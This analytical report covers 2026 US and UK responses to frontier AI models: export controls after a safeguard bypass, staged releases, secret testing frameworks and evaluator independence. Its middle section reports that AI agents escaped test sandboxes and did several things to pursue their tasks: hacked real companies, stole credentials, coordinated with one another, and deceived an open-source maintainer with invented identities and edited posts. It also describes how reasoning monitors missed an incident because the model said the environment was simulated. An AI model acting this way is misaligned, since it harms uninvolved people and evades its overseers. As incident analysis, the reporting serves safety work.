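Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

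On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a frantic effort by Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, according to Axios'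 *They screwed us* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The rule therefore applied to a customer in Toronto, a French engineer visiting San Francisco and some of Anthropic's staff.

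By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, although Americans could in principle have kept using them. The order took effect immediately, Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### The government's case

Officials gave several reasons for the directive. They regarded any model at or above the level of Mythos as a national security matter, and someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

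Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bypass a minor risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official called the company's response "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor adds that officials worried about Chinese access to Mythos, including that China could copy it through distillation.

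There is a reasonable case for acting first and checking later. Amazon knew the model well, officials could not settle a technical dispute in an afternoon, and Anthropic could restore a closed model if the warning proved wrong. A successful attack on a bank or power company would be harder to reverse.

Each reason called for a different remedy. If the problem was the bypass, the controls should have ended when Anthropic fixed it. If the government needed time to strengthen its own systems, the fix was irrelevant. If the concern was Chinese access to Mythos, officials could have started with the list of Glasswing partners. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, so Anthropic could not know what would end the restrictions.

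### The experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who now works at the AI security company Corridor, organised an open letter in which a group of cybersecurity leaders urged Lutnick and Cairncross to reverse the directive. In Hendrix's (2026) interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos said Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but was not unique. He said the harder skill was working through an enormous program for hours and then writing a full chain of attacks. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this.

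Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify individual flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The signatories said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese Kimi model, could do the same, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos added that GPT-5.5 had no classifier to get past.

In later tests by Anthropic, three models that it considers less capable than Fable 5 (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

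Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has published nothing that contradicts these accounts.

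The bypass itself added very little risk by NTIA's marginal-risk test, because people could already get the same help elsewhere. Officials could still reasonably have feared that it was a sign of worse bypasses to come. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that someone would probably find one eventually. This risk was a reason to keep testing and watching for misuse, but a weak reason to remove one model while others with fewer restrictions stayed on sale.

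Stamos suggested that the government made its decision either because officials were genuinely worried and overreacted to something they did not fully understand, or because they wanted to punish a company they disliked. The public evidence is not enough to establish which explanation is right, and both motives may have contributed.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk of an item being used by military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

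The first provision is a poor match for a worldwide ban, since the letter covered users in London as well as Beijing. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the technology has to be "released", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a customer types a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was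 considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

The government's best reply is that selling access transfers some of the technology, because foreign companies can use that access for distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

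Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Four House members, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks for the technical evaluations behind the decision, whether other models had the same ability, and who could restore access. It also asks whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

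### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but talks ended on 16 June without a deal. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

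The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique a minor problem but had trained a new classifier that blocked it more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This inconvenienced defenders and programmers, whose blocked requests Anthropic redirected to Opus 4.8.

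Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with technical staff, computing power for government tests and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It is unclear which of these steps persuaded the department. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody outside the talks knew how Anthropic had met the concern about foreign access.

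### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had by then been showing the model to the government for about a month. A source said the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

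On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to the model. The company had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that each customer would need government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes mixed evidence about the danger. On ExploitBench, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level in its safety framework. It agreed to the limited release as the quickest route to a wide one, but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term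 default" because it kept the tools from defenders and others.

CAISI ran further tests, and on 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not publish the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would begin using the framework. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would cover only American developers' most advanced products, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity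 for AI security*. If so, the vetting would not cover Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the suit on 2 September. That month both sides agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework, the legal authority for the scheme and the documents that identify trusted partners.

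On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found. The government's index of the records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, the day before the order's deadline. The office withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged government documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November.

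Semafor's article partly defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the framework's main use is to give the government a head start on new attack and defence capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to hide test questions and results, but it doesn't explain why a company or its customers can't know which models the framework covers, how long a review can last or how to challenge a decision.

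The secrecy also affects other governments. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, on which most of its work depends.

### Measured against the 2024 strategy

NTIA wanted officials to gather evidence, compare it with a threshold set in advance and choose a suitable response. In June they did little of this in order:

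| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | Amazon's report of a bypass | OpenAI's previews, followed by tests at CAISI |
| Threshold | None in force; officials referred to "Mythos level" | None in force; a source referred to "Mythos-like" capability |
| Main officials | Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick | The cyber and science offices at the White House, and Lutnick |
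| Tool | Export-control directive | Request to the company |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Time until public access | About 18 days | 13 days |

The government had strong evidence that Mythos-class models were unusually good at hacking, and it had months to study that evidence. But it based the directive on a report that nobody in government is known to have checked first. CAISI had little part in the decision.

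Officials had not set a capability threshold, partly because they had until August to do so. But a capability threshold would not have settled the dispute, because Fable 5 had the same capabilities on 12 June as on 9 June, and only officials' confidence in its safeguards had changed. A government that allows a dangerous model to be sold because of its safeguards also needs an indicator of how well those safeguards work and a threshold for when a failure is serious enough to act on.

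The June decisions also departed from the order Trump had just signed, under which the NSA's director decides which models are covered through a standard process. Cabinet members and White House officials instead decided case by case, partly based on phone calls from companies. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so officials had good reason to check its claim independently.

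The directive was poorly matched to the risk. It restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could misuse a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could. In practice everyone lost access, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to fix flaws, and it did nothing about Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department had no power to recall from China.

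The response was fast, however. The letter came little more than a day after Jassy's call, and the models were offline within five hours of the letter. A government can evidently act on a closed model much faster than it can make a new rule, which might take months. The US government moved this quickly by skipping the evaluation and using a power that courts may not uphold.

OpenAI's staged release came closer to what NTIA had in mind. Government testers examined the model before its public release, no customer lost a service they relied on, and the restriction ended after the tests. But OpenAI still had no published standard to meet, and the government had no stated grounds for extending the restriction.

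### Whether this amounts to licensing

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June directive created a licensing regime, because companies now know the government can force a model off the market if it considers the model too dangerous. The article accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls this the worst version of it, because the government acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

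*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar argument about the steps as a whole. Officials decided which standards Anthropic and OpenAI had to meet, who got early access and when the public got access. OpenAI agreed to its limits "voluntarily" two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Lutnick's wording supports this reading, because he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

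Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had predicted that the voluntary order would work this way. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission, so the safest answer for an official was always no. Ball also thinks the delays could do serious economic harm, because developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. But he considers the security concerns legitimate and blames officials and outside advisers who had spent the previous year dismissing them.

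In June and early July, neither company could offer its newest model to the public without the government's agreement, which is what a licence means in practice. The administration can answer that the order explicitly rejects licensing, but that doesn't help a company that has just received an export-control letter. Its more persuasive answer is that OpenAI had a wide release within two weeks, because a short delay for testing is a modest burden. It is harder to judge whether companies still needed the government's agreement after August, because the framework is secret.

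The lack of rules also creates a risk of favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list of trusted partners would make it hard to detect. Just Security expects the largest AI companies to benefit from the arrangement, because the order tells officials to design the framework with developers and mentions no other outside group.

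### Proposals for graduated responses

Several proposals would give officials more choices than doing nothing or shutting a model down. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants every review to end in one of these decisions, with written reasons:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

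In a case like Amazon's report, officials could have imposed conditions and given Anthropic a few days to block the technique. The eventual solution included a new classifier anyway.

De Mooy also wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, even if the tests stay classified. The government has done this in export rules for decades, publishing the encryption key length or computer performance at which controls begin while keeping its assessment methods secret. Mayer Brown suggests doing this under existing rules by publishing a temporary control with technical criteria that apply to every developer. A developer could tune a model to score just below a published threshold, so officials would need to update the criteria and keep some tests private.

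Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could supply the missing indicator for safeguards. Anthropic's version scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on added ability and range of attacks. It might score high on ease of use and ease of discovery, because Anthropic describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale therefore needs a rule for combining the scores. A sensible rule would treat a jailbreak as minor whenever it adds almost nothing to existing tools, however easy it is to use.

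Companies should not have the final say over such a scale, since they would be rating their own failures. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose. The usual objection is that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, because one company's unverified claim led the government to shut down another company's product. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

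De Mooy's most demanding proposal is that a model's release should go ahead automatically if the review period ends without a decision. This would stop officials from delaying a release by never answering. But a fixed deadline is only safe if the evaluators can finish in time. The US center has 20 to 30 staff, and several companies are releasing models within weeks of each other, so some models could reach the public before the center has tested them.

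## Incidents during testing and the machinery of response, July to December 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during cyber tests. A pre-release review, such as the one in Executive Order 14409, could not have prevented these attacks, because they happened during the kind of testing such a review relies on. Governments also needed a way to respond to incidents.

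### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for the test's answers on the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of these problems.

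The design of the test contributed to this. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198. They were supposed to work separately, but they left each other notes on a shared internal server, passed on stolen credentials and divided up the work. Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated to attack a real company until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

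Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept attacking because they had read that the grading software also checked how an agent found its answer, though OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared server. Security staff rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders of the response did not realise that the agents had been coordinating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

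Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the test. On 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI disclosed its role a day later. The disclosure came quickly once OpenAI understood what had happened, but eight weeks after its agents had first reached the internet.

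CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called the incident the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking another company. California's subpoena and the European Commission's reported questions to OpenAI came months later.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model and paused part of its training of newer ones. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident.

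A new rule for severe alerts addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly. Under the rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the test continue even though they knew the alarm was real.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access they did have to a mistake in an outside partner's test environment.

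In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the site that distributes most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model also attacked real systems but stopped after identifying them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

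Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered this in August while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic went on to search about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An AI model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity.

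The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It came to light partly because an outside investigator needed the records, which is a good argument for outside investigations even when a company cooperates.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had taken harmful actions to complete their tasks.

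To test this, Anthropic edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran the model from points in the original transcript. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The incident also exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI relies heavily on the same kind of monitoring. Its agents often wrote openly about hacking a real company, which made them easier to catch than a model whose reasoning dismisses the danger. Anthropic says its live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviours reliably.

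Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR had an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to interview employees. Anthropic has also set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### AISI's own test

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. From 25 to 28 July, it compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the task, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

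In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. Mythos 5 also sent harmful files to real people, and one agent left public notes that helped later agents reuse its accounts.

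On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and helped remove what the agents had left behind. AISI published its report on 4 August.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful. A government test can therefore endanger people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer had no obvious way of knowing that the strangers demanding approval came from a British government test.

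Faulty instructions explain some of the behaviour, because in a number of runs they led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, needed this instruction. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered it soon enough.

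A small trial beforehand might not have revealed the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the task in one of its 35 runs. If that was its true rate and the runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 25% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, which on the same assumptions gives a chance of about 90%. These figures are rough, partly because some agents built on what others had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

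AISI has tightened its network controls and added live monitoring. It now makes staff justify internet access for each test and checks that each task has a solution within the rules. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

AISI made these changes with help from the NCSC and did not run its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. An evaluator that has an accident may therefore lose some of its ability to warn the government about new models.

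Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Two facts count against this: Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and AISI, which saw similar behaviour, has no model to sell. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Meta, Google and Moonshot have also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents.

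### Whether the models knew the targets were real

If Mythos 5 honestly mistook real people for part of the exercise, clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI with simulated copies of the July test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm.

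The researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

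The replays were simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was right, but Järviniemi and colleagues argue that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model writes that nothing is real. This is sensible, because otherwise a model's statement that it was in a test would excuse anything it did there.

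The same uncertainty applies to newer models' better results. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

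AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australia's government has published guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

### What a response requires

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* had argued earlier that testing before release was necessary but could not be the main means of control. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before deploying an agent more widely inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute wanted more emphasis on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permissions regularly.

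The summer's incidents give some idea of how long the basic steps took:

| Incident | From the first attack to detection | From detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | About 3 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic's January incident | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks |

Detection varied far more than disclosure. AISI and OpenAI had security staff watching their networks, while Anthropic found its incidents by reading old records. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, on a similar problem in Australia, where he says it took months to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal.

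**Triage and the power to stop a test.** Someone has to judge how serious an alert is, and someone needs the authority to act on it. OpenAI's staff had good information on 27 June but judged it wrongly. The company is now writing down which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. A government needs the same rules for its own tests. It can only advise on a company's test unless the law lets it intervene.

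OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 17 July without realising that they were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, though OpenAI has not said when. An official serving as a point of contact, with trusted contacts at both companies, might have recognised the link sooner. The role would need weekend cover, since the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday.

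**Authority to investigate.** AISI could reconstruct its incident quickly because it had run the test and held the transcripts. When a company runs the test, officials depend on the company's cooperation or on the legal powers that California and the European Union have begun to use. Investigators need the records to be complete as much as they need access to them, as Anthropic's missed transcripts showed.

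**Plans and exercises.** According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises organisations to practise responding to incidents, keep tested backups and be able to isolate compromised systems while essential services continue. An exercise for an AI incident could start with OpenAI's alert of 27 June. Organisers would give participants only the information responders had that day, then record how long participants took to stop the test and whom they told. This would show whether a plan works when the evidence is ambiguous.

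**Patching and recovery.** OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaws its agents had used, and worked with it on repairs. OpenAI also rebuilt its affected systems and canceled the access the agents had created, including 22 administrator accounts. Private arrangements like this work for a few flaws, but if models find hundreds at once, a government may have to decide which ones software maintainers should fix first.

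Executive Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which could remove duplicate reports and direct each flaw to someone who can repair it. The clearinghouse would be an attractive target for attackers, because a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to them as to defenders. Because it cannot repair flaws itself, it will speed up patching only if software maintainers have enough time and staff.

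### British and American plans

Britain has the most detailed public plans. On 12 October, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. He also promised wider use of AI to find flaws in government systems. Ministers have announced more than they have put into operation:

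| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AISI's tighter network controls and live monitoring | In use since about 1 October |
| Central monitoring of vulnerabilities in British government systems | Working |
| AI searches for flaws in British government systems | Pilots completed, wider use announced |
| British unit to investigate rogue AI agents | £40 million in the October Budget |
| British procedures for containing agent incidents | In development as of 12 October |
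| British rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses | Planned amendments to a bill |
| American vulnerability clearinghouse | Ordered in June, with no new money in the order |

The evidence of results is strongest for patching. Narayan said the central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. In a series of internal events, government staff used advanced AI models to find more than 400 flaws in public sector systems, then fixed them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities from two pilots. The larger number is less informative because someone still has to confirm that a potential vulnerability is real.

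Eight days is a large improvement but still slow compared with an AI attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so it could make about twelve such attacks in a row in eight days. The NCSC's advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours is closer to what defenders will need, but many organisations cannot test and install a patch that quickly. Some will have to disconnect a system until they can patch it, which is practical only if they have planned how to manage without it.

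President Biden's 2023 order imposed a duty to report the results of safety tests but did not set up a way to report an accident during one. Britain's planned amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are more relevant because they would cover near misses as well as serious incidents.

Under such a rule, with a 72-hour deadline like New York's, a report on OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked why the test was still running and warned other companies. But OpenAI's staff did not think the activity serious enough to stop, so they might not have reported it either, and a rule that left the decision to them would probably have failed. The rule would work better if it listed specific events that a company must report, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission.

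Swaelens made a related point about the British plans, that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless companies monitor their agents as they run. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic did not notice its January incident until August.

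## Where the evaluator sits and how independent it is, 2025 to December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AISI feared AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then took charge of a new Cabinet committee on the subject. Three weeks earlier, ABC News had reported that AISI's American counterpart had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Neither body can give companies orders, so their influence depends on their place in government and on who controls their findings.

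### Five places to put an evaluator

Governments have assigned several kinds of organisation to evaluate advanced models. The table compares four existing ones with the licensed auditors that some American lawmakers have proposed.

| Evaluator | Who appoints its head | Who has to listen | Who may publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, a research institute in a ministry | The science ministry | Nobody by law, but it has close links to the prime minister | AISI, which holds back sensitive details | Nothing |
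| The US center, a unit in a standards agency | The Commerce Department, though the White House has intervened | Nobody by law | The center, until the administration stopped it in June 2026 | Nothing |
| The AI Office, part of a regulator | The European Commission | The Commission, which enforces the AI Act | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Documents, access to models and changes to them, backed by fines |
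| The NSA, an intelligence agency | The president, with the Senate's consent | Agencies that apply Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's director decides what to share | Nothing from developers under the order |
| Licensed private auditors (proposed) | Their owners | Nobody, under the main draft | Depends on the licence and the contract | Nothing, though developers would have to hire one |

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers can reshape it without passing a law. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, did so in February 2025, when he changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said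 its work would not change. The institute would also get a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence scientists and the NCSC.

The AI Office is the only evaluator in the table that can enforce a request with a fine. It is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, so its decisions about American companies are rarely purely technical. The AI Act partly guards against this with a panel of independent scientists, who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The Commission can then use its powers, but does not have to.

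Outsiders can't check the NSA's judgements, and developers may not be told about them. Senator Budd noted in June 2026 that Executive Order 14409 lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers. A company could therefore learn that its model is "covered" without learning which ability caused concern.

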